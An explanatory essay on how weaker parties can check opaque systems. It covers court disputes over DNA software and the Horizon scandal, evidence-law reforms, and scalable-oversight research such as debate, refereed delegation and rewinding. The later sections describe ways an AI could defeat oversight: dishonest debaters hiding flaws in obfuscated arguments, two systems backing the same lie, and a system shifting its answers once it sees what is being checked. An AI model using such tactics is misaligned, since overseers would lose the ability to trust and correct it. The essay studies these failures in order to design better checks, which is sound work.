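The case for inspection, which Heimdahl and Matthews made to the New Jersey court, rests on a difference between software and most physical things. A beam that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine, but a program can be right about two similar samples and wrong about a third, because one line of code applies only when a particular condition is met. Someone who reads the code can find such conditions and create samples that meet them.

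For most defendants, a working copy of the program and a good set of known samples would probably be more useful than the code. The largest disagreements between DNA programs have come from thresholds, models and assumptions about contributors, and an expert can explore many of these by changing the settings. Anderson's side had the means to do this, and its failure to produce a damaging test result fairly counted against it. But tests cannot show that a program does everything its developer claims. When the developer has written nearly all the published studies and no outsider has checked the code, there is a good case for letting an expert both test the program and read the code.

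### Does disclosure threaten trade secrets?

Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would pay for TrueAllele's secrets. In its 2012 ruling, the Pennsylvania court went further and reasoned that nobody could market TrueAllele if it were available for free. But letting one expert inspect the code in a locked room does not make the program available for free.

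Siems, Strandburg and Vincent, in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology*, argue that the usual reasons for protecting trade secrets hardly apply to forensic software. One reason is to stop companies from stealing from each other and spending money on defences against theft, but a court order to disclose is not theft. The other is to stop competitors from copying an invention without paying to develop it, which would discourage invention. But laboratories mainly want software that courts will admit, and each favourable ruling makes the next one easier to get, so a competitor who copied TrueAllele would still lack its record in court.

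They also argue that when outsiders cannot examine the software, developers have less reason to spend money preventing errors that mostly hurt defendants. The main customers are police and forensic laboratories, who benefit directly from solving crimes and only indirectly from avoiding wrongful convictions.

STRmix's developers let defence experts inspect its code under a confidentiality agreement. This has evidently not ruined their business, since prosecutors in Lemieux's court said that 84 American laboratories had validated the program and were using it. Schwartz says that STRmix's standard agreement has restrictions similar to those Cybergenetics wanted. However, an Illinois court order for access to STRmix, which Pickett's lawyers used as an example, had no automatic fine.

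A protective order therefore answers most of the commercial objection, particularly if it excludes people who work for competitors, but a small company still bears the cost of arranging inspections in case after case. Demands may also spread to other software. Schwartz reports that within a month of *Pickett*, defence lawyers in a child pornography case cited it twice when asking for the code of an unrelated program. Judges can turn down weak requests because the defence must show a particular need, but the parties still have to argue each one.

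Protective orders do more serious harm to other defendants. Under the Superior Court of New Jersey's order, anyone who saw the code could use it only for Pickett's case, and the duty of confidentiality would continue after the case ended. If an expert found a fault, the next defendant might never hear about it. Judges could reduce this problem by keeping the code secret but allowing experts to report faults to other courts and defendants, because a competitor could learn very little about TrueAllele's code from a short description of a bug.

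## What can the law do when the weaker side cannot check the system?

When a party cannot test a system or find an expert who can, a court can still change who has to prove what, or examine the secret material itself. It can make the deployer prove that the system is reliable, stop presuming that computers work, or presume a fault when the deployer withholds evidence. These remedies mostly make the deployer bear the risk of what nobody else can find out, but they don't give the checker more money or skill. How much they help depends on what the weaker side must show before they apply, and on whether the deployer can satisfy them with a formality.

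### Proving reliability first

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already requires proof of reliability when an expert witness in an American federal court relies on software, as in *Anderson*. The rule does not clearly apply when nobody testifies as an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin says, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant was the perpetrator.

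Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707 to close the gap. The rule covered "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if the same conclusion would have counted as expert testimony from a human witness. The party would have had to meet the four requirements of Rule 702, by showing that the evidence:

- would help the judge or jury
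- rested on sufficient facts or data
- came from reliable principles and methods
- reflected a reliable application of those methods to the case

This gap is fairly narrow. Prosecutors called experts to support the DNA software used against Wakefield, Caneiro and Anderson, so a rule like this would not have helped any of them. The rule would matter more for tools that police officers run themselves.

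The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that the proposal drew two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because parties could otherwise use AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*. Furman's report says the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought this was already happening, especially in criminal cases. But one witness testified in the Committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) to finding no case in which a party offered generative AI's conclusions without an expert. Both claims could be true, because the criminal cases may involve facial recognition, which is not generative AI.

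According to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, the American Bar Association called proposed Rule of Evidence 707 redundant, and the American Association for Justice warned that the term "machine-generated" would cover routine evidence such as GPS data, surveillance footage and electronic health records. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule as written would let in more unreliable testimony, but it did not object to the rule's aim.

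Criminal defence lawyers also had doubts, although the rule might have protected their clients. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL (2026)) objected that the rule "explicitly envisions" evidence without experts. It also warned that states tend to copy the federal rules and could end up with a rule that is hard to change as the technology develops. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems right about the law, since the rule would have added a requirement where none clearly existed. But the defence lawyers may be right about the practical effect, because a rule on how to do without an expert may encourage prosecutors to try.

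### The redraft and the delay

The committee met on 7 May 2026 and rewrote the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

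The explanatory note that would accompany the rule may be more useful to a checker than the rule itself. Under it, judges would consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get access, for instance through research licences. A developer could still keep its system closed, but its customers would then find it harder to get the output admitted. This would put milder pressure on developers than the order in *Pickett*, and a defendant would not have to win a separate dispute over source code. The effect would depend heavily on the judge, because the note lists access as one consideration among several.

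The committee did not send this version out for comment. It wanted to hear from technology experts first, partly to find out whether the rule was necessary. Its parent committee, the Standing Committee, met on 3 and 4 June but did not vote on Rule 707, because Furman's report presented it only for information. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

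The experts met in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel on deepfakes, where OpenAI's policy counsel doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in the future. The panel was relevant to a separate draft, Rule 901(c), which deals with fabricated evidence. The meeting could at most have restarted the process for Rule 707, because the committee had already agreed that the revised version would need a second round of public comment. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Ontario is working on its own civil rules for AI-generated evidence, and *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November.

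Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, and he would treat statements by AI the same way, with exceptions for the more trustworthy ones. Furman's committee thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the lack of cross-examination is also a reason to exclude the statement. Bellin's proposal has a harder problem, which is that lawmakers wrote the exceptions for people, and it is not obvious which of them would separate a reliable program from an unreliable one.

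A duty to prove reliability also falls on whoever offers the evidence, who is not always the richer party. Lydell Grant relied on TrueAllele to get out of prison. An injured worker suing a large employer may rely on phone location data, and if the employer objected, the worker would have to pay for an expert or give up the evidence. The overbreadth complaint therefore matters for fairness as well as convenience, because a requirement that costs a prosecutor's office very little could exclude sound evidence offered by someone who can't afford to prove its reliability.

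### The presumption that computers work

England and Wales start from the opposite position. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes a common law presumption that a computer worked correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it did not. The Expert Witness Institute (EWI) explains that if a party shows that the software may not have been working properly, the burden moves to whoever relies on its output. Showing this is difficult for a party that cannot check the system.

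Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use a document it had produced. Parliament abolished this rule in 1999 on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. Thimbleby's *Law reform driven by understanding computers* notes that presuming the computer was working properly speeds up litigation and avoids technical examination of the system, though it calls the presumption naive. Most computer records in criminal cases are things like till receipts and phone bills, which nobody usually has a reason to doubt.

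In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from breath-testing devices. The example matters because a technician can check such a device against a gas of known strength. An accounting system used in thousands of shops has no equivalent test, and a false shortfall in one branch's accounts looks the same as a theft.

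Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters, who run local Post Office branches, because of shortfalls reported by Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed the software, but in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

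Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the presumption had become almost oppressively difficult to rebut. Sub-postmasters were not IT experts or forensic accountants, so they could not find the faults that would have supported their defence. Even Misra's expert, a computer scientist, lacked a full account of the faults that Fujitsu and the Post Office already knew about. A defendant had to produce evidence of a fault to shift the burden, but the prosecution's side held the best evidence.

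It is harder to say how many convictions the presumption caused. The Court of Appeal quashed the 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and disclosure was already a legal duty. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's view that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, so no court examined the evidence against them in detail.

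The old rule might not have saved them either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in a shoplifting case that a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked could prove they were reliable. By that standard, the Post Office could probably have found a manager to vouch for Horizon. Abolishing the presumption helps only if the law also specifies what counts as proof that a system is reliable.

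### After the call for evidence

The Ministry of Justice sought evidence on reform from January to April 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. This would exclude most photographs and recordings, but the line may be hard to draw because many phone cameras now use AI to alter pictures as they take them.

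Academics from PROBabLE Futures, a research project on probabilistic AI in criminal justice, responded that section 69 and the presumption that replaced it are both outdated. The police now use software to identify suspects from biometric data and to draft witness statements, which is very different from printing out a stored record. They also pointed out that reform would need money and training. Without these, a judge who has to decide whether a system is reliable may rely on whichever expert appears.

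The consultation did not quickly change the law. Amendment 61 to the Victims and Courts Bill would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases. In a February 2026 briefing to Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), the legal charity JUSTICE presented the amendment as a protection against another Horizon scandal, and against unreliable AI evidence and deepfakes. The ministry's page for the call for evidence still listed it as closed, without an outcome, after the government that launched it had left office in 2026.

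Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* describes a House of Lords amendment that would let courts ask whoever submits computer evidence how reliable it is. That could be an easy improvement if courts asked the right questions. Asking for a list of known faults would have helped Misra much more than asking for a general assurance that Horizon worked.

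### Presuming a fault when evidence is missing

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 deals more directly with a party who withholds evidence. It lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Suppose software in an insulin pump miscalculates a dose and injures the patient. The patient must normally prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the manufacturer has the design records and test results.

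Under Article 9 of the directive, the patient must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate, with measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form if the cost is reasonable. This matters because handing over too many technical records can obstruct an opponent as effectively as refusing to provide them. Manufacturers can also ask for disclosure from claimants.

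Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume part of the claim:

| What the court presumes | What must be true |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required |
| The product was defective | It broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| The product was defective | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use |
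| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what they cannot prove is likely |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption for withheld evidence changes a manufacturer's incentives. If withholding evidence had no consequences, a company with damaging test results would have reason to hide them. Under the directive, withholding results counts against the company roughly as much as bad results would, so a company with good results has a strong reason to disclose them. It may still prefer losing one small case to revealing a valuable secret, but then the injured person at least gets compensation.

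The presumption for complex products is more unusual, because it can apply even when the manufacturer has disclosed everything it was asked for. The directive's recitals, which explain its provisions, give machine learning as an example of complexity and say that a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Kennedy and Bergman, who had to explain to a judge how an expert would help them, would have been much better off under a rule like this.

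However, the directive covers very few of the disputes in which people contest AI systems. It applies only to products that come onto the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet been able to apply it. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data they do not use professionally. Discrimination, breach of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves. The defendant is usually the manufacturer or another business in the supply chain, not a deployer who used a working product badly. The directive does not apply in criminal trials. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law that would have extended some disclosure duties and presumptions to other claims about harm from AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

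Presumptions like these could encourage weak claims, because a manufacturer may settle to avoid the cost of disclosure. The plausibility test should stop some of them, but courts in 27 countries could apply it differently. The larger risk is that a manufacturer loses a case over a sound product. If an AI system's workings are too complicated for the claimant to explain, the manufacturer may be unable to explain them either, and would then struggle to rebut the presumption except by showing good test results. Arguably, the company that chose to sell the product should bear that risk, but the presumption only decides who pays under uncertainty, without establishing whether the product was at fault.

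### Letting a court or regulator look

Sometimes a company has a good reason to withhold information from the other party. The EU Court of Justice considered what should happen then in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she was not creditworthy enough. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough, but she had trouble enforcing the ruling.

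The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. An explanation such as "with two more years at your current address, you would have passed" would let her spot an error in the data and challenge it, while revealing little about how the company calculates its scores.

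If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot make a rule that trade secrets always outweigh the customer's interest in seeing the information, as an Austrian provision largely did.

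This solves a problem that a defendant like Pickett faced, because the company no longer decides what is too secret to share. It also costs the customer very little. But a judge who reads the material alone has nobody on the customer's side to suggest what to look for, and may understand it no better than the customer would. A data protection authority is more likely to have technical staff. In either case, the inspection is meant to settle what the customer can see, and does not certify that the score was right.

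The ruling has other limits. The right to an explanation applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The same court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender or other business relies heavily on it. But the general data protection law does not cover the work of police and prosecutors in criminal cases, so Wakefield could not have used it to demand an explanation of his likelihood ratio, even in Europe. Enforcement is also slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling and the Court of Justice's judgment, in a dispute over a contract that would have cost €120 a year.

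### How much should the weaker side have to show?

The four remedies put very different demands on the two sides:

| Remedy | What the weaker side must do | Easiest way for the stronger side to satisfy it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make whoever offers the output prove reliability | Object to the evidence | Call an expert from the developer | Poorer parties may lose sound evidence |
| Drop the presumption that computers work | Dispute the record | Produce a routine certificate | Delay in ordinary cases |
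| Presume a fault when evidence is withheld | Make a plausible claim | Disclose the evidence in an understandable form | Weak claims, and liability for some sound products |
| Let a court or authority inspect | Request an explanation | Give the material to the court or authority | Delay, and a decision that the weaker side cannot fully check |

Lawmakers can reduce weak claims by requiring more evidence at the start, but a party who cannot check the system may be unable to produce it. Under the draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, for example, a party who says that a recording is fake would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Only then would the other side have to prove that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

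This is sensible where false accusations are easy to make and real cases are rare. Brinsa reports that 931 federal judges answered a survey in 2026, and only 15 had seen a litigant challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. But Brinsa also examined eight kinds of evidence that the committee's reporter suggested a challenger could use, such as missing metadata, the lack of an original file or gaps in the chain of custody. A person could see or hear at most two of them in the recording. The rest concern the file's history and surrounding facts, which the party who made the recording will often know far more about.

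The threshold for disclosure could be lower for software with little extra work, because a developer can prepare much of the material once and reuse it in every case. Courts could require anyone who relies on a program's output to provide the program's list of known faults, change log and validation results, without the opponent first having to name a suspected error. If any of this were missing, the court could presume that it would have helped the opponent. The requirement is practical, since Anderson's side received a change log and STRmix publishes a list of its faults. A list of Horizon's known faults could have given defendants the evidence they needed to rebut the presumption that the computer was working properly. Such a list would not reveal faults that nobody has noticed, and a dishonest developer could leave some out, but courts could punish that omission much more easily than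 a failure to mention a fault nobody asked about.

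## How can a weak judge check a stronger system in theory?

A list of known faults helps a checker who can understand them, but it is much less useful when the system is more capable than anyone checking it. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem since the 1980s and have shown that a judge can often check an answer it could never have found, sometimes by asking a few dozen questions about a computation of a billion steps. But many of their methods need a challenger that can find the mistake in a false answer, and the challenger may need about as much computing power as the system it challenges.

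### Checking an answer without being able to find it

Finding two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A judge who is bad at factoring can check the answer without trusting whoever supplied it.

Many claims have no short piece of evidence like this. Proving that a chess position is lost, for example, may require a huge tree of moves and replies. In an interactive proof, the judge instead asks questions and chooses them partly at random so that a liar cannot prepare for them.

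Suppose a colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to him, and somebody claims that one is red and the other green. The judge hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the claimant whether they have changed places. A person who sees the colours will always answer correctly. If the balls are the same colour, a liar can only guess, and has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be nearly certain of the claim despite being unable to see the difference himself, which no amount of money would change.

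An interactive proof must let an honest party convince the judge of a true claim, and must give a dishonest party only a small chance of convincing the judge of a false one. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a fairly weak judge can check any problem in a very large class called PSPACE by questioning one untrusted party with unlimited computing power. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. ("Reasonable" means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.)

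Shamir's proof needs a mathematically precise description of the whole computation. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that the proof fails when the computation relies on a "black box" that nobody can describe in this way, such as a person's judgement of whether a contract clause is acceptable. AI safety researchers therefore turned to methods in which two parties compete.

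### A dispute over a billion steps

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, considered a weak client who gives the same computation to several servers without trusting any of them. Their method guarantees the client the correct answer if at least one server is honest, without the client having to know which one. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes such methods as simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted server.

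Suppose the computation has 2³⁰ steps, or about 1.07 billion. Party A reports that the answer is "yes", and party B reports "no". A judge who worked through one step a second would need 34 years to repeat the computation. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how the judge can settle the dispute much faster:

1. Each party gives the judge a fingerprint of the computer's final state, meaning everything in its memory. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole state, and it is practically impossible to find two states with the same one.
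2. The judge asks both parties for the fingerprint at the halfway point. If the two match, the judge looks for the dispute in the second half. If they differ, the judge looks in the first half.
3. The judge keeps halving the disputed stretch until only one step is left.
4. One party supplies the small part of the memory that this step uses. The judge checks it against the agreed fingerprint, reruns the step and sees who was right.

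If B's computation first goes wrong at step 700 million and stays wrong, the search goes like this:

| Halvings so far | Last agreed state (after step) | Disputed state (after step) | Steps in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 1 | 536,870,912 | 1,073,741,824 | 536,870,912 |
| 2 | 536,870,912 | 805,306,368 | 268,435,456 |
| 3 | 671,088,640 | 805,306,368 | 134,217,728 |
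| 10 | 699,400,192 | 700,448,768 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 699,999,232 | 700,000,256 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 699,999,999 | 700,000,000 | 1 |

B cannot avoid detection by lying about the intermediate fingerprints. Whatever B says, the disputed stretch starts from a state that both parties accept and ends with one they dispute, so rerunning the single step that remains after the halvings will expose the liar. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one more halving.

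The judge can be weak, but the challenger has far more work to do. A must run all 1.07 billion steps to know that B's answer is wrong, and must then be able to report the state at any step the judge asks about. If A saves only the last agreed state and recalculates from there, the dispute requires about another billion steps: half of the computation for the first question, a quarter for the next, and so on.

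In a dispute over DNA software, this method would therefore help only a defendant who had a working copy of the program, the data from the case and enough computing time. Both sides would also have to use the same random numbers, because programs like STRmix otherwise give slightly different results each time. The method would settle only whether the program had run as written, not whether its model of DNA was right.

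### From computations to arguments

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a similar contest for training AI systems whose work people cannot judge directly. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters choose a single line of argument to follow, so the judge does not have to hear everything about both places.

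To estimate how much debate could achieve, Irving and his co-authors replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm. Without help, such a judge can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If an AI system proposes answers, the judge can also handle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as how to factor a large number. Each further round of replies can extend the range of questions the judge can handle, and when the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE. For any problem in that class, there is a fast judge for which the correct answer wins if both debaters play perfectly.

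One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half, and she answers four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. After two more splits, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge can reject this by noticing that 15 = 3 × 5, without counting any primes.

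The same debate about primes up to 2²⁰⁰ would need only 200 splits. But Bob would have to know which half was wrong each time, and the best counting method that Irving and his co-authors cite would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. The theorem doesn't account for this time because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power.

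Irving and colleagues called the results about complexity "analogies only" and said that experiments would have to show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also said the debaters need to be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one might tell lies that the other could not refute. Their solution was to use the same model for both sides. A company that trains an AI system can easily do this, but an outsider challenging that system may not have a copy.

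The judge's time is less of a problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question debate can settle, a judge needs to inspect only a few places in the transcript. The number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

### A flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater may be unable to expose a lie even when the two debaters are equally strong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges, many of them on physics problems. The team found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics, such as using a word ambiguously and choosing its meaning later. But the team could not stop dishonest debaters from defending a false answer with a long argument that both debaters knew contained a mistake, though neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

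They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can pick a number X and argue that no factor is smaller than X and no factor is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't reliably say which without being able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can split each range repeatedly, and the honest debater still won't know where to object.

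Checking steps at random does not help much. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 1,000 of them has only a 0.1% chance of finding the mistake. The judge also cannot just believe a debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might be able to explain why the liar's argument looks suspicious. They worried more about the physics arguments, in which a debater picks a supporting claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer were wrong, then supports that claim with another chosen the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

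Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if the debaters have enough computing power to find a single mistake in it, or if it would take many mistakes to make the conclusion wrong. Debate then covers a much smaller class than PSPACE, roughly the problems for which the debaters could write out a complete proof for a judge to check. They believe that many important decisions fall outside it. An expert may be right to trust a conclusion because of long experience, yet be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can follow.

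In a debate, a dishonest debater chooses the steps, and can choose ones that neither side is able to work out. Refereed delegation avoids this problem because both parties run the same fixed computation, and an honest challenger who repeats it can always find the first wrong step.

### How much computing power does an honest debater need?

One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) have one AI system carry out the task and record every step. A second system points to a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that for a task of T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T.

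This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power, so in this version the debaters do not have to be equally strong. The honest debater only has to be able to do the task and show its work.

The result has three main conditions:

- A person with enough time could check the complete written argument.
- The participants can question separate copies of each debater that cannot communicate with each other.
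- When people's judgements vary, the final answer does not depend too much on small changes in them. If the probability of each judgement changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K points, where K is a fixed number.

In one example, an AI system reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in that study's methods. If a second system objects, human raters look at the study, and the first system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

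A fixed number of judgements can still be very large. The published protocol requires 192 × d² × log 100 answers to the disputed question, where d is 150 × K, rounded up. If K is 1, this is about 20 million answers (using natural logarithms), because the judge has to detect errors as small as 1 in 600. A practical version could probably use cruder estimates, and the computer-checked version of the proof has different constants. But the theorem describes how the required work grows and does not show that anyone could carry it out in practice. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also left open what happens when human judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

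Writing out everything can also take a lot of work. An AI system that wrote a large program would have to explain in advance why every part of it worked. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to avoid this while also dealing with obfuscated arguments. In their version, a "prover", Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an "estimator", Bob, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate turns out to be.

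Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true part, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that part the same way, he will be off by about 1 point. She gains very little from hiding the flaw, because Bob only has to avoid errors that Alice can detect and doesn't have to find the flaw himself.

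Under the theorem, an honest Alice can win against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer all the smaller claims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities do not greatly affect the conclusion. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average reward low using a limited multiple of her computing power, whether or not her argument is stable. A true claim may therefore lose if no stable argument for it is available, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim.

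To see what stability means, suppose a conclusion rests on three true claims, and errors give each a 1% chance of appearing false. The conclusion could fail up to 3% of the time if it needs all three claims, but at most 1.5% of the time if any two are enough. This method therefore suits arguments from many independent pieces of evidence much better than a long proof in which every step must be right.

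Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but their formula allows for a very large difference. It includes the factor q × 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts into which Alice splits each claim. The factor is 1,536 for three parts and more than 10 billion for ten. Stability matters even more when the aim is to guarantee correct answers. In a debate with ten rounds after the opening one, needing all three claims instead of any two raises the limit on Bob's computing power by a factor of about 4 million. These are upper limits from a proof, and a real debater might need much less. But the theorem does not show that an honest estimator could succeed with computing power close to its opponent's.

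Bob also needs access to Alice. In the proof, he works out his probabilities by running her strategy many times. This is easy for a developer that trains both systems, but harder for an outside evaluator who can send the model only a limited number of questions.

An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three co-authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses a new definition.

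A company might want to win a debate without revealing its evidence, much as Cybergenetics wanted to prove TrueAllele reliable without revealing the code. Zero-knowledge proofs let cryptographers do something like this for many mathematical claims. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends an impossibility result about such secrecy to debates that depend on a black box and have an honest opponent with limited computing power. The result applies even to a weak form of secrecy that would only stop the opponent and the judge from working out the evidence together.

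### Doing without a truthful opponent

Debate does not help if both systems support the same lie. Chen and colleagues therefore looked for ways to check a single untrusted system on tasks that involve human judgement. No method can do this efficiently for every task. If one wrong judgement can change the result, the judge may have to check every one.

Their method works when the result is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose more than 5% would have to be wrong to change the answer. A system that reports a false answer must then have got more than 5% of the judgements wrong. A judge who checks 60 of them at random has at least a 95% chance of finding an error, whether there are a thousand judgements or a billion. Chen and her co-authors think many tasks could be made robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking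 the majority answer.

The difficult part is stopping the system from changing its answers once it can tell what the judge is checking. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this by saving the system's state and restoring it before each question, so the system cannot remember earlier questions and adjust its later answers to fit them.

They tested the method on computations that consulted a small image classifier, which stood in for the human judge. The largest computation consulted it about 67 million times, but the checker typically needed only about 76 consultations. The saving in time was smaller. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation made more than about seven million consultations. For the largest computation, checking took an eighth of the time, not counting a one-off preparation step.

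Rewinding works only if the checker controls the machine and the AI system cannot store notes elsewhere. The developer can usually ensure both much more easily than an outside evaluator can. With rewinding, control over the system can replace a truthful opponent.

The judge in these proofs is an algorithm that never misreads anything, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a person who makes mistakes. In its main example, an AI system claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, then picks one at random and asks the system for the records that show it is met. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails, and accepts it once the passed checks provide enough evidence.

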